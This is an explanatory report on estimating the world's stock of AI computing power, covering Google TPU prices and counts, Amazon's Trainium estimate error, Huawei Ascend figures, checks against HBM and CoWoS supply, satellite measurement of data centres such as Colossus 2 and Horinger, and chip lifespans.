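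- Advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins the die and the memory. Epoch AI infers this cost from TSMC's packaging revenue and capacity.
- Power delivery parts, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

Memory can be the largest part of a chip's production cost. At $15 per GB, the TPU v7's memory would cost about $3,000, more than half of the estimated total.

Gross margin is the share of the price that remains after production costs, so:

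Price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500 at a margin of 60%.

| Chip | Cost to Broadcom | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| TPU v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| TPU v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| TPU v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

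The price ranges are much wider than the cost ranges because Broadcom's margin is uncertain. In early 2024, Tan said custom chips could earn margins close to the company's average, then about 75%. During 2025, Broadcom repeatedly said they earned less than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. When an analyst suggested 45% to 50% on an earnings call in 2026, Tan firmly disagreed. Epoch AI settled on about 60%, with a range of 50% to 65%. A v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the bottom of that range and $14,300 at the top, so the same spending could buy 43% more chips at the lower price.

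Outside estimates mostly support the table. One semiconductor research firm estimates nearly the same prices for the v5e, v5p and v6e, but only $8,000 for the v7. The Information, a technology news site, reported $12,000 for the v7, and another analyst estimated $13,000.

### A year of TPUs, worked through

The last input is the mix of models. In Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2024, about 66% of the TPUs were v5e, 24% were v5p and 10% were v6e. The average price was therefore:

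0.66 × $2,700 + 0.24 × $6,000 + 0.10 × $4,100 = $3,632

If Google spent $7.25 billion, the middle of the range for fiscal 2024, it bought about 2.0 million chips. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 2.2 million for the calendar year, which ends two months later and so includes more of the growth.

Those 2.0 million chips come to about 670,000 H100e. The v6e makes up 10% of the chips but 28% of the compute, because it is nearly five times as fast as the v5e. If 20% of the chips were v6e and only 56% were v5e, there would be 4% fewer chips, because the average price would be higher, but 17% more compute.

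Epoch AI's first version of its TPU estimates had an error of this kind. Google says little about its production mix, so the estimates rely heavily on conversations with experts. After experts commented on the first version, Epoch AI concluded that production of both the cheaper and the larger TPUs switches quickly from one model to the next, without the long overlap typical of Nvidia's chips. In January 2026 it revised the estimates to assume faster transitions and slightly lower margins. This raised the estimate of TPU compute by 36%, but the number of chips by only 5% and total spending by 3%, according to its changelog (Epoch AI, 2026).

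Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom was shipping about 800,000 TPUs a quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100e. That total is three times the compute Google bought in all of fiscal 2024. The average chip counted as 2.5 H100e, up from about 2.1 a quarter earlier. A TPU v7 counts as only 2.33, so the shipments probably included some faster chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of Google's next chip, the TPU 8i, in its fiscal third quarter.

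These figures are hard to reconcile with a projection in The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) that Google will ship 4.3 million TPUs in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for the second and third quarters add up to about 1.3 million. If first-quarter shipments matched the second quarter's, Google would have to ship 2.5 million TPUs in the fourth quarter, three times as many as in the third. Either the projection is too high or it counts chips at an earlier stage than delivery.

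### When outsiders buy TPUs

The method assumes that Google is the only buyer of TPUs, which stopped being true in 2026. Broadcom now also sells TPUs directly to Anthropic. In September 2025, it announced the first large order, worth about $10 billion, as coming from a new custom-chip customer. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, understood the buyer to be OpenAI. Three months later, Tan revealed that it was Anthropic and that the order was for TPUs, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. An analyst who had subtracted the order as another company's chip would have left about $10 billion worth of TPUs out of the count.

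Prices differ between buyers too. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* says that the $10 billion buys about 400,000 TPU v7s, or $25,000 each, about twice the $12,000 that Google is thought to pay. SemiAnalysis describes Google's outside sales as whole systems, so part of the money presumably pays for racks and networking. Dividing the $10 billion by Google's price would give 833,000 chips, more than double the reported number. Epoch AI plans to switch to the average price paid by all TPU customers.

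Broadcom's chips for OpenAI and Meta were also ramping up by its third fiscal quarter, and the company expected AI semiconductor revenue of $21.7 billion in the fourth, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. If custom chips still make up 65% of that, an error of ten percentage points in the TPU's share of custom-chip revenue would change the TPU estimate by $1.4 billion, or about 117,000 chips at the v7's price.

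Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs. This will make the split harder still, because analysts may no longer be able to match each customer to one chip. Tom's Hardware reports that Google has also taken on a second design partner, MediaTek. Broadcom's revenue will not include any TPUs that Google buys through MediaTek.

### Amazon: an estimate 1.1 million chips too high

Amazon also uses outside design firms, Marvell and Alchip, but they reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs, and Epoch AI doesn't try to work back from their revenue. Its first estimate, in early January 2026, started from data centres instead. Amazon had built two large sites for Anthropic under the name Project Rainier, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one in Madison, Mississippi. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI could estimate how many Trainium2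 chips they held. It then scaled that number up to the whole world:

Total Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2

The result was about 2.5 million chips. According to a note in the data table, Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded two million.

Amazon said in its earnings release on February 5, 2026 that "Trainium2 is fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed", and on the earnings call it said "over 1.4 million". In March, Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 estimate to 1.4 million chips. The cut removed about 0.7 million H100e, or nearly 5% of the 15 million Epoch AI had estimated for the world in January.

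Amazon's figure of 1.4 million chips "landed" is an uncertain count of the chips delivered by year-end. The actual number would be higher if "landed" means already running, and lower if the figure includes chips delivered in the five weeks between the end of the year and the release. Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10%.

Epoch AI has since published the inputs to a version of its data-centre model:

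| Input | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 at New Carlisle, end of 2025 | 714,000 | 500,000–1,000,000 |
| Trainium2 at Madison, end of 2025 | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| The two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 | – | 70–85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 | – | 60–90% |

This version has a median of 1.9 million and an interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, so the true figure is just inside it. The formula shows how sensitive the total is to the two shares, even with the number of chips at the sites fixed at 1.03 million:

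| Assumptions | Total Trainium2 |
|---|---|
| Both shares at the bottom of their ranges | 2.5 million |
| Both shares in the middle | 1.8 million |
| Both shares at the top | 1.4 million |
| Both shares in the middle, but 500,000 chips at New Carlisle | 1.4 million |

These inputs give 2.5 million only if the two sites held about 41% of all Trainium2 chips, while Amazon's figure implies 74%. There was already evidence for a high share, since SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needed far more of the chips than Amazon did. But nobody had published the share, and Epoch AI calls its range of 60% to 90% a rough guess.

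The sites may also have held fewer chips than Epoch AI thought, as the last row of the table suggests. Amazon had confirmed only "nearly" 500,000 at New Carlisle by October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites had 750,000 Trainium2 chips online by the middle of that year, but that is also the total Amazon had received by then in its revised timeline (300,000 in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025). These figures are consistent only if every Trainium2 was at the two sites, and Anthropic was already using some elsewhere. Both kinds of error probably contributed.

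A forecast made a year earlier was more accurate than the data-centre model. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging capacity to predict that the company would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the 300,000 from 2024 gives 1.4 million.

Epoch AI has less confidence in its Trainium estimates than in those for any other chip family. The estimates for Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, are the least certain, ranging from 200,000 to one million chips for 2024. These chips are only about 30% as fast as Trainium2, so even a million of them would make up about a fifth of the compute in Amazon's own chips.

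### Trainium3 and Amazon's later disclosures

Trainium3 is a larger gap in the estimate of Amazon's chips. Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 of them in 2025, but Amazon said only that the chip was in use and in strong demand. In February 2026, Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its model, accepting that this might make Amazon's total too low.

Amazon's statements since then don't give a count of Trainium chips. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that chief executive Andy Jassy said in October 2026 that the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That comes to roughly 570,000 a quarter, or 2.3 million a year. Amazon also installs Nvidia's chips, and Jassy didn't say how many of the accelerators were Trainium.

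Amazon's chip revenue isn't enough to count its AI chips either. The chip business passed $25 billion in annualised revenue by December 2026, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), but Amazon's own chips also include Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, a networking and security chip. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027. If it sells the chips outright, analysts may then have a selling price. To estimate total computing power, they will also need to know the mix of models, because Amazon expects Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, to have up to ten times the computing power of Trainium3.

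### Huawei: choosing between other people's estimates

Epoch AI compares other organizations' estimates for Huawei because it has neither a supplier's accounts nor a company disclosure to work from. The estimates for 2024 mostly agree. The Chinese news outlet 36kr reported about 400,000 shipments of the Ascend 910B, and SemiAnalysis and Bernstein each estimated 450,000, but the Financial Times reported only 200,000. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 shipments of the newer 910C.

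The estimates for 2025 are much further apart:

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total | In H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

The last column uses the factors implied by Epoch AI's totals, about 0.35 for the 910B and 0.77 for the 910C. For the Commerce Department, the low end of the range assumes all the chips are 910Bs, and the high end assumes they are all 910Cs.

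The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips would mean that Huawei's output more than halved in a year of strong Chinese demand. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. That count would leave out chips made with the TSMC logic dies or foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei imported until the US tightened its export controls. The figure could therefore be a fair estimate of what China can make by itself but far too low for Huawei's total Ascend production.

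Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's estimates differ by 15% in the number of chips but by about 40% in compute, because SemiAnalysis estimates a much faster switch by Huawei to the 910C. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs for the year, which is closer to Bernstein's number. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's estimate because SemiAnalysis published far more detail and specialises in semiconductors, whereas the other estimates are known only from press reports.

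Epoch AI's total for 2025 is 530,000 H100e (90% interval: 450,000 to 620,000), up from 180,000 in 2024. The interval seems too narrow, since Bernstein's chip numbers come to about 390,000 H100e, well below its lower end. In its data table, Epoch AI calls the intervals for Huawei's unit numbers "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally.

The main public figure for 2026 comes from Bloomberg, which reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C output. From a base of 300,000 in 2025, that would be 600,000 chips. SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei had already passed 600,000 in 2025. Meeting the target would therefore mean either rapid growth or a slight decline, depending on which 2025 figure is right.

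In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Estimating Huawei's total from this site would require knowing what share of all Ascend chips it holds, the same kind of unknown that made the Trainium estimate unreliable.

### The chips left out

The public record is thin for most of the chip families that Epoch AI leaves out:

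| Chip | What is known |
|---|---|
| Meta MTIA | Hundreds of thousands deployed by March 2026, mostly slow older models |
| Microsoft Maia | Some deployed, number unknown |
| Intel Gaudi | Missed a $500 million sales target in 2024, then aimed for 200,000–250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025 |
| Groq | Told investors to expect $500 million in revenue in 2025 |
| Cerebras | Has a major deal with OpenAI, but has published little about shipments |
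| OpenAI's own chip | Broadcom began shipping it in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 |

Epoch AI believes these chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It bases this partly on estimates of how much memory and packaging capacity the industry uses, and partly on the argument that a chip maker as large as AMD would be hard to overlook.

A rough calculation supports the claim for the end of 2025. A later Epoch AI count puts the chips it covers at about 20 million H100e, so the others would need more than 2 million to exceed 10%. A Gaudi 3 is roughly equal to an H100 on paper, and Intel would have added at most 250,000 H100e if it had met its target. It probably missed the target, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025. If Meta had 500,000 chips, each a fifth as fast as an H100, they would add another 100,000. To pass 2 million, Microsoft and the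 start-ups would need well over a million H100e between them, which seems very unlikely given how little they have reported.

The limit almost certainly still held in late 2026, because the total compute of the chips Epoch AI counts has grown so fast. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e, the amount the omitted chips would have needed to reach the limit a year earlier. Groq's chips may also start to be counted, since Nvidia has in effect acquired the company. If Nvidia reports their sales as compute revenue, a model that divides that revenue by GPU prices will count them as GPUs.

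New sales in 2027 are less certain. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Tan describes a commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips in 2027, as part of 10 gigawatts by 2029. Meta is due to start receiving the first gigawatt of new MTIA chips in the second half of 2027. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or about twice that including its share of the rest of the data centre, so 1.3 gigawatts could power about 930,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's chip alone could add more than a million H100e in its first full year.

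## Checking the counts against chip parts and data centres

Analysts can help test the chip counts by estimating suppliers' output and data centres' capacity, which they can do without knowing what any chip seller earned. Each chip contains memory, packaging and silicon that only a few suppliers can make, and each needs power and cooling in a building that satellites can photograph.

### The parts in a chip

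Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a model of three chip parts: HBM, processor wafers and CoWoS packaging. Processor wafers are the silicon discs from which TSMC cuts the logic dies. CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) is TSMC's advanced packaging process, which puts those dies and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

For a given number of chips, the model works out the amounts needed like this:

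HBM cost = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Processor wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Packaging yield, the share of packages that work, is in all three formulas because a failed package takes its processor and memory with it.

Take one million of Nvidia's B300, which has 288 GB of HBM and two dies. Suppose that HBM costs $15 per GB, that 15 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer and 60 dies on a processor wafer, and that 95% of packages and 70% of dies work. These are round numbers for a chip of this size, set against supply figures that come or follow from Epoch AI's estimates:

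| Part | Needed for one million B300s | World supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $4.5 billion | $35 billion | 13% |
| CoWoS | 70,000 wafers | 640,000 wafers | 11% |
| Processor wafers | 50,000 wafers | 3.8 million wafers | 1.3% |

HBM and CoWoS can therefore expose a count that is much too high. Processor wafers can't, because phones and PCs use most of them.

The supply figures are partly estimates too. Micron, one of the three HBM makers, put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' figures for the end of each year (35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month in 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 in 2025) and assumes steady growth in between. For processor wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process by an assumed price per wafer. This gives 4% to 13% more 3-nanometre wafers per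 quarter in 2025 than SemiAnalysis estimated.

### What the parts allow for 2025

The model starts from the sales-based chip counts, so only its supply side is independent of them. It assigns each chip's parts to the quarter when the factories probably used them, eight to ten weeks before the sale, and adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold.

Unsold chips affect this check because they use up parts but don't appear in sales. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, equal to about 700,000 H100e. Nvidia also wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s after the US restricted them in April 2025. Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimate of what an H20 costs to make gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports. This is good evidence for the cost estimates, but it doesn't test the number of chips sold.

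Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 90% of the world's HBM by value, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 10% of advanced processor wafers. Nvidia used 69% of the HBM. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the four companies used more than 90% of both HBM and CoWoS and about 12% of processor dies, so the percentages depend somewhat on modelling choices.

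The counts are at least physically possible. Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts the chance that estimated demand exceeded supply in 2025 at about 5% for HBM and roughly zero for CoWoS. The margin is smaller in some individual quarters, with the four companies' estimated use reaching 99% of CoWoS capacity in early 2025 and 97% of HBM supply at the end of the year. Both figures are sensitive to assumptions about timing.

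This test mainly limits how much the counts could understate production. If the four companies' counted chips used 90% of the HBM, and the estimates of supply and memory per chip are right, their true production, weighted by memory, can be at most about 11% higher than counted (100 ÷ 90). The test doesn't set a similar limit on overstatement, because the leftover HBM and packaging may have gone to other chip designers or stayed unused.

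The limit is too loose to settle the disagreement over Blackwell, because both counts fit within it. Nvidia announced three million Blackwell chips by October 2025, about 460,000 more than the revenue model gave. The extra chips would have needed $1.3 billion to $2.0 billion of HBM, and about $3.5 billion was left over in 2025.

The HBM that the four companies did not use is more informative about China. Its share of the total supply fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2024 to 15% in the next quarter. This matches reports that Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks of HBM to China in December alone.

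Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, and the 910C, which joins two such processors, needs about eight. The 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would have needed about 5.6 million stacks. The December shipments could have supplied all of these if most of the shipments went to Huawei. But SemiAnalysis is the main source for both the chip and stack figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the chip estimate.

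Other analysts' figures mostly agree with the component model, except for Google's chips:

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan), 80,000 (Global Semi Research) |
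| Nvidia, share of HBM, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| AMD, share of HBM, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |
| Amazon, share of HBM, 2025 | 6% | 8% (TrendForce) |

JP Morgan's figures for Google cover all of Broadcom's wafers, which could include chips for Meta. If the whole difference between JP Morgan's figures and Epoch AI's were TPUs, Epoch AI's estimate of 2024 TPU production would be about 27% too low. Meta's chips probably explain some of the difference, but JP Morgan hasn't published its method, so nobody outside the bank can tell how much.

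### Measuring a data centre from above

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute, because it is hard to extract the type and number of chips and the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that GPUs can't be seen from above, but argues that images can still confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's site database.

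Those estimates depend mostly on cooling. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many of them a building can run. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to its size and fans. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies.

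Images of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling from these. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Permits can also show a site's power capacity more directly. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and the applications list their number and size. Operators often install enough generators to cover the site's peak power demand, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have less backup capacity than that. Epoch AI therefore compares several sources where it can. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW.

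The cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison. This comparison overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned it on some of the same data. A further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. The analysts first put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, an unrealistic amount for one building, because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

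### Turning megawatts into H100e

If the type of chip is known, its rated power gives the number of chips:

Chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × 1.74)

The chip's conversion factor then turns that number into H100e. The 1.74 covers the other equipment a chip needs, such as central processors, memory and networking. Epoch AI derived it from Nvidia's large Blackwell racks and uses it for servers from other companies too. At its peak, the whole site needs 1.2 to 1.4 times the IT power, mainly because of cooling, so it draws 2.1 to 2.4 times the chips' combined power ratings.

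The first cluster at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how many different things a figure in megawatts can measure. The cluster has 110,000 B200s in GB200 racks, and Nvidia rates each chip at up to 1,200 watts.

| What the figure covers | Power |
|---|---|
| Chip ratings alone | 132 MW |
| Servers, as SpaceX reported | 210 MW |
| All IT equipment | 239 MW |
| Whole site, at 1.4 times IT power | 335 MW |

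Dividing 335 MW by 1,200 watts would give 279,000 chips, two and a half times the real number. An analyst who took metered consumption for capacity would count too few chips because, according to Epoch AI, data centres use only 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average.

### Three sites

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* cannot use the cooling model, because Amazon cools the site with outside air and the buildings have no obvious cooling equipment. Instead, it estimates power from regulatory filings and timing from images. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating roughly five months or more after its roof is finished, once the generators are in place.

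By that rule, the first seven buildings were running by June 2025, with 398 MW of IT power. A Trainium2 uses about 500 watts, so they could hold 398 MW ÷ (500 W × 1.74) = 457,000 chips, or 300,000 H100e. This chip count is 9% below the roughly 500,000 that Amazon confirmed in October. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was using one million Trainium2 chips across three states by then. So the site estimate was roughly right, and the overcount of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips came mostly from later buildings and from scaling up the estimate to cover chips elsewhere.

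The chip count for Colossus 2 comes from SpaceX's stock-market filing, and images provide an independent check. The filing describes 110,000 GB200s and at least 330,000 GB300s, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* converts into 1.11 million H100e and 946 MW of IT power. The cooling equipment visible in June 2026 could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW, which are 10% and 5% below the 946 MW estimate.

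Satellite images are also useful for checking a company's own claims. In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed that xAI's Colossus 2 site had reached 1 GW, but satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

Huawei's site at Horinger has neither a filing nor a published chip count. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates each building by signs that its cooling is running. Satellite images from March 2026 showed one building with a crane over it and no water vapour above its cooling towers, so Epoch AI left it out. In May, the images showed coloured streaks on the fans, which appear when the blades turn while the satellite records one colour after another, so Epoch AI added the building.

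| Site | IT power | Compute | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (June 2026) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (October 2026) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| Horinger (August 2026) | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |

Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute. It has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power, but Huawei's chips produce much less compute per megawatt.

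The 7% is uncertain even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact. If the estimate of Horinger's power is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the percentage could be anywhere from 5% to 10%. Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks are occupied, a rate reported for the whole district. If all the racks were full, the percentage would be just under 10%. By late November, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e, which would lower the 7% to 5.5%.

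### How much of the world the lists cover

Adding up the compute at known sites gives a lower bound on the world's total. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a total of 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that they held 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI calculated the 46% by comparing the sites' total with its sales-based count, so dividing the sites' total by 46% to get a world total would just return that count. The interval around the 46% is also very wide, and would put the world total between 1.3 and 3.3 times the compute at the known sites.

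Epoch AI is also more likely to miss compute in some kinds of data centre than in others. It mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and may miss sites below 100 MW. Its cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can each house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

An older Epoch AI data set, built from news searches and public lists of supercomputers, covers less. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* estimates that it covers 10% to 20% of the computing power in GPU clusters as of early 2025. The data set includes 20% to 37% of Nvidia's H100s but only 12% of its A100s, so estimating the mix of chips from it would overstate the H100's share.

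State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* is stricter. It relies mainly on operators' disclosures, separates deployed chips from those being installed or only announced, and doesn't fill in undisclosed numbers. For Colossus 2, it lists 550,000 deployed chips in September 2026, or 1.39 million H100e, within 6% of Epoch AI's November figure. For Abilene, it lists at least 131,000 chips, because Oracle, which owns them, had disclosed deliveries for only one quarter. Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene, 1.02 million H100e, implies about 400,000 Blackwell chips. The two figures are compatible because the lower one is a minimum, but treating it as the total would leave out two-thirds of the site's estimated compute.

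### Errors the methods share

At most sites, nobody outside the company knows which chips are inside. Epoch AI then infers the type from its data on who owns which chips, assuming that companies install chips one quarter after they are sold. Those data rely partly on analysts' estimates to divide Nvidia's sales among the largest buyers, so an error there would carry over into the site estimates. The ownership figures for xAI, and partly those for Amazon, come from the site research itself. Epoch AI says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the ownership data. It uses a similar conversion from megawatts to Nvidia chips to estimate OpenAI's compute.

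The component model overlaps more subtly with the TPU counts, since both depend on estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity. If analysts overestimate that capacity, they will underestimate the cost of packaging and therefore the price of a TPU, so they will infer too many TPUs from Google's spending. The same mistake would raise the estimated supply of CoWoS, so the inflated count would pass the check more easily.

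Some of the outside confirmation is also weaker than it looks because it is not fully independent of the model. Epoch AI uses SemiWiki's capacity figures in its component model, then cites SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of that capacity as support for its results.

Neither physical method tests the conversion factors, because an Ascend 910C needs the same memory and electricity whatever its undisclosed 8-bit speed. If that speed is no higher than its 16-bit speed, and if most of Horinger's chips are 910Cs, the site's compute would be closer to 4% of Colossus 2's than 7%, even though the estimates of its buildings, fans and power would stay the same.

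## From quarterly sales to the installed stock

Adding up chip sales gives all the AI compute ever delivered, which is more than the compute in use. Some chips are still waiting for installation, and others have failed or left service. To get from sales to the stock, an analyst updates the total each quarter:

stock(t) = stock(t−1) + deliveries(t) − retirements(t)

In the January 2026 version of its sales table, Epoch AI counted a stock of 12.6 million H100e at the end of June 2025 and deliveries of 3.9 million over the next three months. It does not subtract retired chips, so its total for the end of September was 16.5 million.

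| Period | Deliveries | Stock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million H100e | 0.28 million H100e |
| 2023 | 1.29 million | 1.57 million |
| 2024 | 5.31 million | 6.88 million |
| January to September 2025 | 9.66 million | 16.54 million |

These figures predate the cut to the Trainium2 estimate, which lowers the last total to about 16 million.

### Why retirements matter little while sales grow fast

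Suppose that deliveries grow by a factor of *g* each year and that the latest year's deliveries are *D*. Everything ever sold then adds up to:

D + D/g + D/g² + … = D × g ÷ (g − 1)

The latest year's share of this total is 1 − 1/g. *n* years earlier, the total was smaller by a factor of gⁿ, so chips more than *n* years old make up 1/gⁿ of the current total.

| Yearly growth in deliveries | Sold in the last year | Over two years old | Over four years old |
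|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 70% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 2.5× | 60% | 16% | 2.6% |
| 2× | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 1.4× | 29% | 51% | 26% |

The real data fit this pattern. In the January table, the four quarters to September 2025 account for 70% of the compute delivered since 2022.

If every chip stopped working after four years, ignoring retirements would overstate the stock by less than 3% at growth of 2.5× a year. At 1.4× a year, about a quarter of the counted compute would come from chips that no longer work. After a slowdown, the error would grow gradually. If deliveries had been growing 2.5× a year and then stayed flat for four years, chips over four years old would make up 29% of all the compute ever sold.

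Random failures matter more than retirement at a fixed age, because they also affect new chips. If a constant fraction *h* of working chips fails for good each year, the share still working is:

ln g ÷ (ln g + h)

With *h* at 9%, the loss is about 9% of the total at 2.5× growth and 21% at 1.4×. The loss at 2.5× growth is small compared with the uncertainty in most of the chip counts. In both cases the stock still grows at the same rate as deliveries.

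### How long AI chips last

Epoch AI subtracted failed chips in an earlier analysis from February 2025 that covered only Nvidia. It drew on two studies of large machines. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs in the Titan supercomputer for six years and found that each GPU failed every 2.9 years on average. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while Meta trained a Llama model on 16,384 H100s, or about one failure per GPU every nine years (16,384 × 54 ÷ 268 ≈ 3,300 days). Not every failure destroys the chip, so both figures are lower bounds on a chip's average lifespan.

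Epoch AI assumed an average chip life of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Nvidia's installed compute came to about 3 million H100e with an average of three years and about 4 million with an average of nine, and the growth rate stayed at 2.3× a year in both cases.

David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, estimates that about 9% of GPUs and 5% of ordinary processors fail each year, according to *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025). He expects a chip to be useful for training for only 18 to 24 months, and then for inference for another five years. Most of the public dispute is about how long a working chip is worth running, rather than how often chips fail.

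*AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argues that an H100 is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than its inference can earn. It also argues that strong demand for old chips should show up in rental prices. It acknowledges that these prices are opaque, but treats the available ones as evidence against the industry's case.

The H100's rental price looks far above the electricity limit, though. According to Epoch AI, an H100 and its share of the other computing equipment draw about 1.45 kW, and the chip rented for about $1.30 an hour in August 2025. With 30% more power for cooling and a price of 10 cents per kWh, the electricity costs 19 cents an hour. The rental price would have to fall by 85% to reach that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that GPU rental prices instead rose by about 30%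 in early 2026.

A power shortage could lead operators to retire chips sooner. An A100 system provides about 340 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,200 for a GB200 rack. An operator that can't get more electricity could therefore produce about 3.5 times as much compute from the same power by replacing A100s that still work and make money.

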